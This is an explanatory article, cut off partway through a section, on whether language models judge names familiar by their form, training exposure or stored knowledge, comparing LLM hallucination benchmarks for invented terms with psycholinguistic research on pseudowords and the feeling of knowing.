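# Whether language models judge a name familiar by its form or by what they know

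## What it means for a language model to find a name familiar

A large language model is a program that has learned to predict how a text continues from a very large body of text, which includes many names. When somebody asks the model about a person, a drug or a battle, its reply shows whether it treats the name as something it can talk about. This is a familiarity judgement, whether the model states it outright or researchers infer it from the model's internal state. Judging a name familiar is different from recalling facts about it. People can recognize an actor's name without being able to think of a single film, and a model's familiarity judgement may likewise not match what it can say about the person or thing the name refers to.

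Models often misjudge whether a name is familiar. Jung and Gonen (2026) assembled more than 60,000 invented terms and names for *PhantomBench*, and none of the 23 models they tested reliably declined to describe them. Four names can help distinguish the several possible causes of such an error. Aspirin is a famous drug, and nomifensine is an obscure antidepressant that its maker withdrew in the 1980s. Clutterine is an invented name that Jung and Gonen's procedure blended from parts of real medical words, and a search of 3.4 billion documents did not find it. Zxqvort is also invented, but it does not look like a drug name.

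### Form, exposure and stored knowledge

Suppose a model judges the name "aspirin" familiar and "Zxqvort" unfamiliar. Its judgment may depend on surface form, the string itself apart from anything known about the drug. The relevant feature of the form is mostly wordlikeness, or how closely a string resembles the real words or names of a language. The judgment may instead depend on exposure, or how often the whole name appeared in the training text, regardless of what information the text contained about it. Or it may depend on stored knowledge, meaning facts about the drug that the model can produce or recognize without being given them.

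A model can see a name often without learning a particular fact about the thing it names, even when that thing is famous. Thousands of documents mention a famous bridge, but only a small fraction of them give its opening year. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) concludes that each specific fact needs enough mentions of its own, so growing fame improves a model's grasp of the name far more than its grasp of the date. Exposure can also differ between names for the same thing. A drug may appear often as "aspirin" and much less often as "acetylsalicylic acid". *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) counts the two kinds of mention separately because models do not always give the same answer when a question uses a different name for the same thing.

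In ordinary data, though, the three rise and fall together, because text that repeats a name usually also contains information about whoever or whatever it names. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency in the training text and the probability that the model OLMo recalls it correctly.

A language model receives a name's form as tokens, the units of text it reads, which are often fragments of words. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, tends to keep common strings whole. GPT-4o's tokenizer keeps *glass* in one piece, as *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) notes, but typically splits a pseudoword (a pronounceable string that follows a language's spelling patterns but is not a word) into several. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) found that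 non-words more often had the higher token count, but that the reverse was far from rare.

Famous names also tend to have fewer tokens. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, compared famous Polish athletes such as Robert Lewandowski with obscure real ones and with invented ones such as "Roman Lewandowicz". Under one tokenizer, the famous names averaged 3.19 tokens, the obscure ones 3.98 and the invented ones 3.90. Guessing that the name with fewer tokens is the famous one requires no knowledge of sport, but it does somewhat better than chance. For a random pair of one famous and one invented athlete, the guess is right about 68% of the time under this tokenizer and 61% under a second. For telling an obscure athlete from an invented one, the same rule is close to chance under the first tokenizer but right about 64% of the time under the second.

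For a follow-up in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) chose invented names so that token count was little better than guessing at telling them from real ones. Token count also seems to be more a by-product of frequency than a separate cause. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) split names by token count and frequency, and found that frequency was the main factor in whether a model could reproduce a name from its internal representation of it.

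A harder confound is that wordlikeness is largely exposure to *other* names. Clutterine looks like a drug name because its ending occurs in hundreds of real ones. The model has never seen the whole string, but it has seen the parts many times.

### How a model stores a fact and gets it back

As Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread*, a language model computes an internal state for every token position in each of several dozen layers, and the state at one position can draw on earlier positions but not on later ones. Attention moves information between positions. Between attention steps, MLP blocks transform the state at each position separately. Much of the evidence indicates that facts are stored in the weights of these blocks, the numbers that training adjusts.

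When a language model processes the unfinished sentence "The Golden Gate Bridge is in", its early layers combine the tokens of the name into the state at the name's last token. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the simplest possible form of the next step, in which a single strong weight connects a feature for the bridge to a feature for "in San Francisco", so that activating the first also activates the second. Attention then carries the information about the city to the end of the sentence, where the model produces its next word.

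*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this outline as the standard account but adds that several mechanisms contribute to one answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a similar route in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The details vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) locates recall mainly in early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL and a small LLaMA model, but mainly in early attention layers in models based on Qwen. All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026.

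A model also computes a state for the last token of an invented name such as Clutterine. If that state resembles those of real drug names, the model may associate Clutterine with things that are true of real drugs.

A model's failure to produce a fact does not show that its weights lack it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as encoded if the model can usually supply it when given the original Wikipedia passage up to that point, and as known only if the model can also answer four questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the test facts, but without intermediate reasoning they could not recall 25–33% of them. Encoding rates for popular and rare facts differed by a few percentage points, while recall rates often differed by more than 25 points. A model may therefore have stored more about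 nomifensine than its answers show.

Single words behave similarly. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six open models definitions and asked for the word. When a model failed to produce an English word in 21 attempts, it could still pick that word out of four options in about 11 cases for every one in which it could not. Because a model can pass a multiple-choice test by inference, they also tried giving the correct first letter. This raised the rate at which models produced the word by 50 percentage points over a plain retry.

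Findings about familiarity therefore depend on how a study defines "known". Ferrando and colleagues label a name known if the model gets at least two attributes right and unknown if it gets all of them wrong, and they discard the cases in between. They concede that a model may guess an attribute, or know the entity but miss the attributes on the list. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, ask an open question and give credit only for a specific, correct fact that nobody could guess from the prompt. Fictional people scored 0.02 or less on their scale from 0 to 1, so the test rarely counts made-up facts as knowledge. It can still miss facts that the model has learned but fails to retrieve.

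### Four ways to observe a familiarity judgement

The most direct method is to ask the model a yes-or-no question about whether the thing exists, such as "Is there anything called Clutterine?"

A presupposing question, such as "When was Clutterine first introduced?", takes the name's existence for granted, and any substantive answer counts as treating the name as real. The two methods can give very different results for the same model. On invented terms, Jung and Gonen found that Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly affirmed existence 6% of the time but supplied a meaning 42% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B affirmed existence 14% of the time and supplied a date only 1% of the time. Answers to presupposing questions therefore reflect familiarity along with other things, including how readily the model contradicts the user and how easily it produces the kind of answer requested. A model also sometimes silently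 substitutes a real term with a similar spelling, so its answer may not be about the name in the question.

Researchers can also ask for confidence. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, pose the question "Can you answer this question correctly?" and compute

J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

where P is the probability that the model assigns to each word as its reply. This yields a graded score where a yes or no would hide the difference between 0.51 and 0.99. Ferrando and colleagues put a similar question about names ("Are you sure you know…?") and found that Gemma 2 2B leaned towards yes even for names it knew nothing about.

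Another weakness of stated recognition is that it seems to reflect a name's general fame rather than the model's own knowledge. Li and Shi asked models which of two names they recognized better. Each model's ranking followed how widely the panel of 36 models knew a name (a rank correlation of about 0.6) but had almost no relation to that model's own record on the names it demonstrably knew.

The remaining method examines a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the prompt, instead of its answer. Researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from those numbers. In Brzezinka's first study, probes separated famous from invented names almost perfectly before the model had produced a word. Yet in 2,520 sampled answers about athletes, two thirds of them obscure or invented, the same models refused twice and hedged once. Evidently,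 activations can contain information that doesn't determine the answer. Laubrock reports a similar result for negated statements. Probes detected whether the statements were true with perfect or near-perfect accuracy in every model, but several models' answers made no use of this information. However, a probe will use any difference between the two lists it learns from, including spelling.

### Hits, false alarms and what they can hide

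A model's yes to a real name is a hit, and its yes to an invented name is a false alarm. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study recognition memory, combines the hit and false-alarm rates. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the standard version, in which each item evokes a signal and the judge says yes whenever the signal's strength exceeds a threshold. For names, signal strength follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on d′/2 for real names and −d′/2 for invented ones. The distance between the two centres, d′, is sensitivity, or how well the judge separates real names from invented ones. The threshold, c, is the criterion, or how readily the judge says yes overall, and a positive c means the judge is reluctant to say yes.

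Both follow from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F, by the formulas that Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ (z(H) + z(F)).

Here z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Imagine three models that each judge 100 real and 100 invented names:

| Model | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | AUROC implied by d′ |
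|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 50 | 0.99 | −0.50 | 0.76 |
| B | 50 | 16 | 0.99 | +0.50 | 0.76 |
| C | 98 | 50 | 2.05 | −1.03 | 0.93 |

A and B are both right 134 times out of 200 and separate the lists equally well, but A answers yes far more readily. Dong and colleagues found such a pair when they tested when models call an external tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool and Phi called it on most examples. The criterion also shifts with the wording of the question, since some models are biased toward the word "No". Jung and Gonen's results should be read with the same caution, because the models that most often declined to describe invented names also tended to decline more often on real ones.

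AUROC needs no threshold. It is the chance that a score ranks a random known item above a random unknown one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. If two real names score 0.9 and 0.6 and two invented ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the real name scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. The 68% given above for token counts is an AUROC of 0.68.

None of these measures identifies which property a model uses to judge a name familiar. One model might answer every question about every name, while another accepts only names that look right. Benchmark builders try to make their invented names plausible, and on a list of names like Clutterine both models would have a false-alarm rate of 100%. Adding real drugs such as aspirin and nomifensine wouldn't distinguish the models, because both accept those too. That takes implausible names like Zxqvort, which only the first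 model would describe.

Including odd names among the invented ones can also make the results misleading. If half of the 100 invented names are odd, a model that judges only by form will accept nearly all the real names, all 50 plausible invented names and none of the odd ones. This is model C in the table, which has the highest sensitivity of the three models but may not have stored any facts about the drugs.

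### Three views and what they predict

There are three views of what makes a name familiar to a language model. The first is that a name is more familiar the more it looks like real names of its kind. The second is that the model detects whether its weights contain facts about the bearer. The third is that familiarity reflects how often the string occurred in training, and that recalling facts is a separate process.

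| Basis of the judgement | Aspirin | Nomifensine | Clutterine | Zxqvort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface form | familiar | familiar | familiar | unfamiliar |
| Stored knowledge | familiar | familiar if the model holds facts about it | unfamiliar | unfamiliar |
| Exposure | strongly familiar | weakly familiar | unfamiliar | unfamiliar |

All three views predict the same answers for aspirin and Zxqvort, so those names cannot distinguish between them. Clutterine can separate the form view from the other two, but only if the model rejects Zxqvort when asked the same question. Otherwise, a yes to Clutterine may only reflect a general tendency to say yes. Nomifensine is a weak test between knowledge and exposure, because a rare name usually comes with few facts. A better test would use a name that appears often in the training text with little information about its bearer, or one that appears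 rarely but with a detailed description. The views can also be true together. A model might use stored facts where it has them and the form of the name where it has none, in which case it would be right about aspirin because of what it knows and wrong about Clutterine because of how the name looks.

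## How people judge made-up words

Psychologists have been showing people invented strings since at least the early 1970s, usually in a lexical decision task. The participant sees a string of letters on a screen and presses one key for "word" or another for "not a word", and a computer records the answer and response time. Most answers take less than a second. The task requires only a familiarity judgement, since a participant can correctly accept a word without being able to define it.

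In this task, people accept a real word faster when many other words have nearly the same spelling, but they reject an invented string more slowly when it has many such neighbors, as Braun, Kronbichler and colleagues (2019) summarize in *A model-guided dissociation between subcortical and cortical contributions to word recognition*. Resemblance to known words pushes people towards answering yes, even when the string isn't a word.

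### Measuring how close a string is to real words

The best-known measure of neighborhood density is Coltheart's N, the number of real words that differ from the string by one substituted letter. For the pseudoword *mave*, changing the first letter gives cave, gave, have, nave, pave, rave, save and wave. Changing the second gives move, and changing the third gives mace, made, make, male, mane, mare, mate and maze. Changing the last letter gives no common word, so N is 17. With a dictionary that also lists eave, fave, lave and mage, N would be 21. For Zxqvort, N is 0.

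N is of little use for longer strings because few long words differ from another word by only one letter. N is 0 for both *dokstine* and *Zxqvort*, even though any English speaker can pronounce *dokstine*. The only neighbor of *clutterine* is "cluttering", which has nothing to do with medicine.

*Moving beyond Coltheart's N* (Yarkoni, Balota and Yap, 2008) introduced a finer measure, OLD20, which is the average Levenshtein distance from a string to the 20 closest words. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. A low OLD20 means a string is wordlike. Mave has its 17 substitution neighbors at distance 1, plus mauve and maven, which each take one insertion. If the twentieth word is two edits away, Mave's OLD20 is (19 × 1 + 1 × 2) / 20 = 1.05. The words closest to Zxqvort, such as export and cavort,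 are three edits away and most of the others are four, so its OLD20 is nearly 4. In three large data sets, OLD20 predicted lexical decisions better than N did.

### Why resemblance pushes people towards yes

Grainger and Jacobs (1996), in *Orthographic Processing in Visual Word Recognition*, proposed a model that accounts for both halves of the pattern. Reading a string partly activates the stored form of every similar word. Braun and colleagues describe three rules that then compete to produce the answer:

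- If the activation of any single word reaches a threshold, the reader has identified that word and says yes.
- If the total activation across all words is high enough, the reader says yes as a fast guess.
- If a time limit passes before either happens, the reader says no.

The last two thresholds are adjustable. High total activation lowers the bar for the fast guess and extends the time limit.

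The made-up word *mave* weakly activates similar real words, such as *cave*, *made* and *move*. None of them reaches the threshold for identification, but their combined activation is high, so the reader takes longer to decide that *mave* isn't a word and sometimes guesses that it is. A real word such as *cave* gets the same boost from its neighbors, and there the fast guess is correct. *Zxqvort* activates almost nothing, so the reader rejects it quickly. Meaning plays no part in this process. The fast guess depends only on total activation, so it is a judgement by form.

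The generalized neighborhood model, which Bailey and Hahn (2001) proposed in *Determinants of Wordlikeness*, turns the same idea into a score for how wordlike a string seems. The score for string *i* is a sum over all the words *j* in the language:

S(i) = Σⱼ (A·fⱼ² + B·fⱼ + C) · exp(−D·dᵢⱼ)

Here dᵢⱼ is the edit distance between the sounds of the string and those of the word, D sets how fast a word's influence fades with distance, and fⱼ is the logarithm of the word's frequency. The researchers fit A, B, C and D to people's ratings. With the squared term, words of medium frequency can count for more than very rare or very common ones.

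Suppose that every word has a weight of 1, that D is 1 and that spelling stands in for sound. A word one edit away then adds 0.37 to the score, and a word four edits away adds 0.02. Mave gets about 7 points from its 19 closest neighbors alone, while Zxqvort gets about half a point from its closest 20. Bailey and Hahn found that ratings were predicted both by neighbors and by phonotactic probability, which is how common the string's sequences of sounds are in the language. A string can therefore seem wordlike without being close to any particular word.

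It is well established that people reject GREAN, which comes from the common word *green*, faster than SLEAT, which comes from the rarer *sleet* (Tiffin-Richards and Schroeder, 2018). Summed activation does not easily explain this. If common words are activated more strongly, GREAN should produce more total activation and take longer to reject. One explanation is that readers quickly retrieve *green*, check its spelling against the string and notice the mismatch. If so, knowing the original well should make an imitation easier to reject, and somebody who follows football should reject "Roman Lewandowicz" more easily than somebody who has only half heard of Robert Lewandowski.

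### Real roots and endings

Spelling distance does not account for groups of letters that carry meaning. To measure the effect of such groups, Martínez-Tomás, Guasch and colleagues (2026), in *When the meaningless make sense*, made four pseudowords from each of 1,200 Spanish nouns by combining its real or scrambled root with a real or scrambled suffix. *Delicadeza* (delicacy), for example, became *delicadura*, in which both parts are real but Spanish does not combine them, and *dadelicrua*, in which neither part is real. About 27 native speakers rated each of the 6,000 nouns and pseudowords from 1 to 7 for how likely it was to be a Spanish word.

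| Type of string | Example | Mean rating | Range of ratings | Mean N | Mean OLD20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real word | delicadeza | 6.60 | 4.28–7.00 | – | – |
| Real root, real suffix | delicadura | 3.88 | 2.07–6.42 | 0.49 | 2.74 |
| Scrambled root, real suffix | dadeliceza | 3.07 | 1.46–5.60 | 0.22 | 2.98 |
| Real root, scrambled suffix | delicadrua | 2.86 | 1.60–5.68 | 0.20 | 2.95 |
| Scrambled root, scrambled suffix | dadelicrua | 2.44 | 1.32–4.25 | 0.05 | 3.49 |

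A real suffix raised the rating more than a real root did, although N and OLD20 barely differ between those two rows. A standard ending probably raises the rating of an invented drug name in the same way. The size of the suffix effect is uncertain, however, because the base words contained 1,127 different roots but only 108 suffixes. Raters kept seeing the same endings and, as Martínez-Tomás and colleagues acknowledge, may have relied on them more than usual.

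Within each type of pseudoword, N, OLD20, similarity to the base word, the frequency of the parts and raters' emotional responses together explained only 8–19% of the variation in wordlikeness. Arousal, or how calming or exciting people found the string, accounted for the largest share of that.

*Delicadura* follows the rules of Spanish as well as *delicadeza* does, and the main difference is that raters have come across *delicadeza* before. Most of the gap between 3.88 and 6.60 must therefore come from exposure or knowledge rather than form. But the highest-rated pseudoword scored 6.42 and the lowest-rated real word 4.28, so no cut-off on this scale would separate all the real words from all the pseudowords.

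*The English Pseudoword Lexicon Project (EPLeP)* (Marson, Bonandrini and colleagues, 2026) measured how people reject different kinds of invented strings, using about 1.4 million lexical decisions from 1,416 English speakers in the United States. Three of its four experiments each paired the same 4,378 real words with a different kind of invented string, and the fourth mixed all three kinds. The table covers the first three experiments. Its last column gives d′, calculated from the average hit and false-alarm rates.

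| Invented strings in the list | Example | Time to a correct no | False alarms | Real words accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpronounceable letter strings | iprwvca | 580 ms | 1% | 92% | 3.7 |
| Simple pseudowords | dokstine | 775 ms | 4% | 85% | 2.8 |
| Real stem plus real suffix | plungable | 860 ms | 9% | 80% | 2.2 |

Sensitivity (d′) fell from 3.7 to 2.2 although the real words were the same in all three experiments. Participants also became more reluctant to accept real words when the invented strings looked more like real ones. Values of d′ from different lists of names therefore cannot be compared directly, whether the tests are of people or language models.

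Mixing the three kinds of strings doubled false alarms for stem-plus-suffix strings to 18%, but left those for simple pseudowords at 4%. Perhaps participants set a looser standard when many of the made-up words were obvious, and only the most wordlike strings met it.

Marson and colleagues also found that, across all the invented strings, those with a low OLD20 took longer to reject and drew more errors, as the neighborhood account predicts. Within a single kind of string, though, the effect on time was mostly reversed, and the less wordlike strings took longer. Marson and colleagues suspect that length is responsible, because long strings take longer to read and also tend to have a high OLD20 (the correlation was 0.65). They advise users of the data to rely on length rather than OLD20. Comparisons of wordlike and unwordlike names need to match them for length, or they may measure the effect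 of length instead.

One explanation for why unpronounceable strings are so easy to judge comes from an older two-step theory. In this theory, readers first quickly estimate how familiar the string is and answer at once if the estimate is very high or very low. Otherwise, they do something like a spelling check. "Plungable" needs the second step because both its parts are familiar, and it also suggests a meaning, something one can plunge.

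In *The processing of pseudoword form and meaning in production and comprehension*, Chuang, Vollmer and colleagues (2020) trained a simple linear model on the forms and meanings of real words, then used it to compute a meaning for each of a large set of spoken pseudowords. Measures from this model predicted listeners' decision times better than neighborhood density did. Even a string that nobody has heard before can evoke content through its parts, much as a language model's internal state for an invented drug name may resemble its states for real ones.

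### When a made-up word seems familiar from before

A person who accepts a real word in a lexical decision task may be responding to its form, to having seen it often or to knowing what it means. Cordier, a psychologist at the University of Poitiers, and her colleagues separated the effect of meaning from the other two by comparing words of equivalent frequency. People rated words whose meaning they knew as the most familiar, words they recognized but could not define as less familiar, and words they did not know at all as the least familiar. Knowing a word's meaning evidently makes it more familiar, but a word can be somewhat familiar even to people who don't know what it means.

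In recognition memory experiments, which give the researcher more control, participants study a list of items and later judge whether each test item was on it. They say yes more often to pseudowords than to words, whether or not the items were on the list. Arnould's dictionary entry *pseudoword effect* traces this finding to Greene's *Recognition Memory for Pseudowords* (2004). Greene suggested that a new pseudoword can seem familiar because its letter patterns match those of the pseudowords on the list.

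A follow-up, *Featuring old/new recognition* (2008), found strong support for this explanation of the false alarms but not of the hits. The extra hits fit better with the theory that people notice a discrepancy. The standard example in the experiments that *Fluency-Based Production and Memorability-Based Reduction of False Alarms in Recognition Memory* (Tam, 2006) builds on is *hension*. It is surprisingly easy to read for a string with no meaning, and people may attribute that ease to having seen it before.

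When hits and false alarms rise together, memory researchers usually infer a shift in the criterion, and they have often dismissed such shifts as bias. *Tulving's (1989) Doctrine of Concordance Revisited* argues that many of these shifts reflect a real experience of remembering and deserve study in their own right.

In *False memories from nowhere*, Gatti, Petilli and colleagues (2025) tested whether the meanings that pseudowords suggest can lead people to falsely recognize them. They had 63 Italian speakers memorize 15 lists of 12 pseudowords. They estimated each pseudoword's suggested meaning with fastText, a program that represents a word as the average of learned vectors for the word and its five-letter fragments. A pseudoword has no vector of its own, so the estimate comes only from its fragments. Participants falsely recognized 20% of the new pseudowords closest in estimated meaning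 to the studied list and 9% of those furthest from it.

Similar spelling also increased false recognition, and it seems to have mattered more than similar meaning. Adding spelling similarity to a statistical model improved the fit by 22 points on a standard scale (AIC), and then adding estimated meaning improved it by another 6. The two kinds of similarity were only weakly correlated (0.28), which suggests that the effect of meaning was not just an effect of spelling. But the meanings were estimated from letter fragments, so the experiment shows that people respond to what a form suggests. It doesn't involve any stored facts about what the string names.

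Exposure can also make a string familiar when there is nothing to know about it. In *A Reexamination of Stimulus-Frequency Effects in Recognition*, Reder, Angstadt and colleagues (2002) had 19 people study 80 meaningless four-letter strings, such as *nime* and *treg*, over five weeks. Participants saw some strings 10 times and others up to 360 times. In recognition tests during the first week, both hits and false alarms rose with the number of exposures. By the end, the frequent strings still drew more false alarms than the rare ones but fewer hits, as common real words usually do.

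Reder and colleagues explain this with two processes. Each exposure strengthens the memory of the string itself, which makes it feel familiar in any context. Each exposure also links the string to another occasion, which makes any one occasion harder to recollect. Participants had almost no knowledge about the strings, so the experiment showed that exposure alone was enough to create false familiarity. Randomly assigning strings to frequencies ruled out their form as the cause.

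### The dispute over the feeling of knowing

People often feel that they know an answer they can't recall, and they can predict better than chance whether they will recognize it. Psychologists call this the feeling of knowing, and Fu and colleagues took the title of their study of language models from this phrase. An early explanation was that people directly detect the answer in memory. In later theories, people infer from clues that the answer is there, but the theories differ on which clues people use.

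Reder and Ritter (1992) argued in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* that the feeling of knowing an answer comes from familiarity with the question's terms. Their participants saw unfamiliar arithmetic problems, some of them many times, and had less than a second to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it. The experimenters then paired familiar numbers with a different operator, creating problems whose answers nobody had learned. Participants still tended to choose retrieval when they had seen the numbers often. Since they had no answer in memory to detect, the numbers themselves must have produced the feeling.

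Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, argued that the feeling of knowing depends on how much information comes to mind as people search their memory. He had people memorize short nonsense strings of letters and later try to recall them. The more letters they produced, right or wrong, the more confident they were that they would recognize the whole string. On this account, the feeling is usually accurate only because most of what comes to mind is correct. A question that brings a lot of wrong information to mind should produce a strong feeling of knowing even in someone who doesn't know the answer.

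The two experiments are compatible because Reder and Ritter measured a quick decision made before any memory search, while Koriat measured a considered one made after it. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) combined the two theories in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics to Feelings of Knowing*. In their account, familiarity acts first and determines whether a person searches memory. The amount of information that comes to mind acts later, and mainly when the terms were familiar enough to start a search. They found this interaction in experiments with general-knowledge questions, where accessible information raised the feeling of knowing more when the terms of the question were familiar.

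The combined account suggests that an invented name could pass for a known one in two stages. Clutterine looks enough like a drug name to start a memory search. The search then brings up that it is a drug, probably a tablet and probably on prescription, all from the name's ending. Under Koriat's theory, this is accessible information, although none of it is stored knowledge of Clutterine. Zxqvort fails at the first stage, so no search begins. An answer full of plausible detail is therefore not good evidence that a judge has used more than the name's form.

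### Claiming to know things that do not exist

Some psychologists measure false claims of knowledge directly. In *The Over-Claiming Technique*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) asked people to rate their familiarity with 150 names and terms from subjects such as history and physical science. One in five was made up. The science items, for example, included the real terms *photon* and *plate tectonics* and the made-up terms *cholarine* and *ultra-lipid*. The researchers used signal detection measures to score separately how well people told real items from made-up ones and how readily they claimed familiarity overall. Accuracy correlated with intelligence test results, and readiness to claim familiarity correlated with narcissism and other measures of self-enhancement.

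People's belief that they know a subject well can also make invented terms from it seem familiar. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) found that people who thought they knew a lot about personal finance were more likely to claim knowledge of invented terms such as "pre-rated stocks". In another of their experiments, people who had just taken an easy geography quiz claimed to know more nonexistent places than people who had taken a hard one. The quiz changed how knowledgeable people felt, but both groups saw the same names, so neither the form of the names nor exposure to them explains the difference.

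These questionnaires cannot measure the influence of form because every invented item was meant to sound plausible. Lexical decision experiments are more informative about form because their invented strings range from plausible ones like "plungable" to implausible ones like "iprwvca".

### How a judge that went by form would behave

A human or machine that judged names only by their form should accept invented names more often the more wordlike they are, even among names of the same length. Names that combine real parts in a new way should mislead it most, and N or OLD20 alone may not identify those.

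A judge that went only by form should also make mistakes about real names. Xeljanz is a real arthritis drug, but it looks less like a typical drug name than the invented name Clutterine does. Such a judge would find Clutterine more familiar than Xeljanz, regardless of how often it had seen Xeljanz or what it knew about the drug. Lists that contrast ordinary real names with plausible invented ones miss this kind of error.

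People do not judge made-up words by form alone. Marson and colleagues' participants correctly rejected 91% of the stem-plus-suffix strings when the list contained no other made-up words. Form still affected them, most clearly by slowing their correct answers. A language model might likewise reject both Clutterine and Zxqvort but still be influenced by form, if it consistently gave "yes" a higher probability for Clutterine.

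## The view that models go by how a name looks

If a model describes something that does not exist, and the name never appeared in its training text, the model cannot be drawing on stored facts about the thing or on having seen the name before. The obvious remaining explanation is the form of the name. The case for the form view therefore depends on how often models do this, and whether they do it more when the name looks plausible.

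### Names made from real parts

The main evidence comes from PhantomBench, for which Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real terms and names from 17 sources. To blend two words, they cut each one next to a common prefix or suffix and joined the front of the first to the back of the second, so "enteric" and "macromolecule" became "entermolecule". They swapped half the words in a real term for blends or for words from other terms, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". For events and creative works, they attached a rarer word to a frequent pattern from the same category, as in "Battle for Wagner".

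The procedure produced 109,573 candidates. Jung and Gonen searched for each one in Dolma, an open text collection of more than 2.6 trillion tokens, and discarded the 28% that appeared there. After they thinned out overused patterns, 62,411 names remained. Some of these may exist outside Dolma. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash with Google Search to check 2,260 of them, and it flagged 4.6% as real. Excluding those hardly changed the results.

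Each model answered questions about whether the named thing exists, what it means, and when and where it originated. Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified each answer as an abstention or a hallucination. Abstentions include answers that admit ignorance, suggest a typo or ask for context. Any other answer counts as a hallucination, on the grounds that nothing true can be said about something that doesn't exist. Gemini's classifications agreed with those of four human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

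Jung and Gonen ran six models on the full set. The hallucination rate was 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, 9.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 33.9% for Mistral 7B and 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B, with the other two in between. All six are small, but a larger model also hallucinated. On a sample of the terms, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 explained the meaning of 51%, compared with 26% for Llama 3.1 8B.

These rates show that a plausible name is often enough to get an answer, but not that the models answer because the name is plausible. Every model saw the same names, so the tenfold spread in rates must come from differences between the models, including how readily they answer any question.

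### What the question adds

When asked whether an invented thing exists, the six models said yes in 16.2% of answers on average. When asked for its date, place or meaning, they supplied one in 22%, 29% and 33.4% of answers respectively. These last three questions presuppose that the thing exists, and the models accepted this more often than they asserted it themselves.

Recent models show the same pattern. The table gives hallucination rates on samples of 1,060 invented terms and 1,200 invented names of events, works and places.

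| Model | Exists? (terms / names) | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% / 10% | 33% / 32% | 12% / 38% | 16% / 40% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7% / 9% | 37% / 19% | 7% / 11% | 19% / 22% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% / 9% | 42% / 31% | 14% / 14% | 27% / 28% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 4% / 5% | 55% / 62% | 55% / 56% | 73% / 80% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than its predecessor, 3.5 Flash, in seven of the eight comparisons. GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, had the widest gap, affirming the existence of only 4% of the invented terms but naming a place for 73% of them.

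Since the names are the same in every column, form alone cannot explain the differences between questions. A supporter of the form view can reply that many names help to answer some questions and not others. For example, "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" includes the festival's city. Qwen 3 8B gave a place for 34% of the invented festivals and a date for only 11%, and a likely reason is that festival names include a place more often than a founding year. The parts of a term also suggest what it would mean, which helps with questions about meaning. Jung and Gonen also asked about a term's etymology, uses and related concepts, and models hallucinated more on these than on dates and places. They suggest this is because such questions allow a wider range of plausible answers.

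Presupposition has a large effect in medical conversations too. Researchers working with Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, wrote 300 queries that each mentioned one invented detail as if it were real, such as a lab test called "serum neurostatin". Six chatbots hallucinated in 50% to 82% of cases, according to HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*. For example, "Helkand Disease" was described as a rare genetic disorder that causes malabsorption and diarrhea. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* reports that a one-line warning in the prompt sharply reduced the errors. The warning did not change how the invented terms looked, so much of the original error rate must have come from the models' tendency to accept what the user presupposed.

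The existence question is therefore the cleaner measure of familiarity. On that question, the two newer Gemini models call only 6–9% of invented names real, though a general tendency to answer "no" would also keep that figure low.

### Changing only the ending

The names in PhantomBench are all meant to be plausible, so it can't be used to compare plausible names with ones like Zxqvort. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for drugs. Drug names suit it because international naming rules assign many endings to particular classes of drug, such as *-cillin* to penicillin antibiotics.

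The researchers started from 653 real drugs that illustrate these naming elements. From ampicillin, they made *dimicillin*, with a nonsense stem and the real ending, and *dimiglimto*, with the same stem and a nonsense ending of the same length. In one test, ten models chose among the definition that the ending implies, two unrelated definitions and "non-existent drug". In the other, the models answered a patient's question about whether the drug suited a condition, and a judge model decided whether the answer treated the drug as real.

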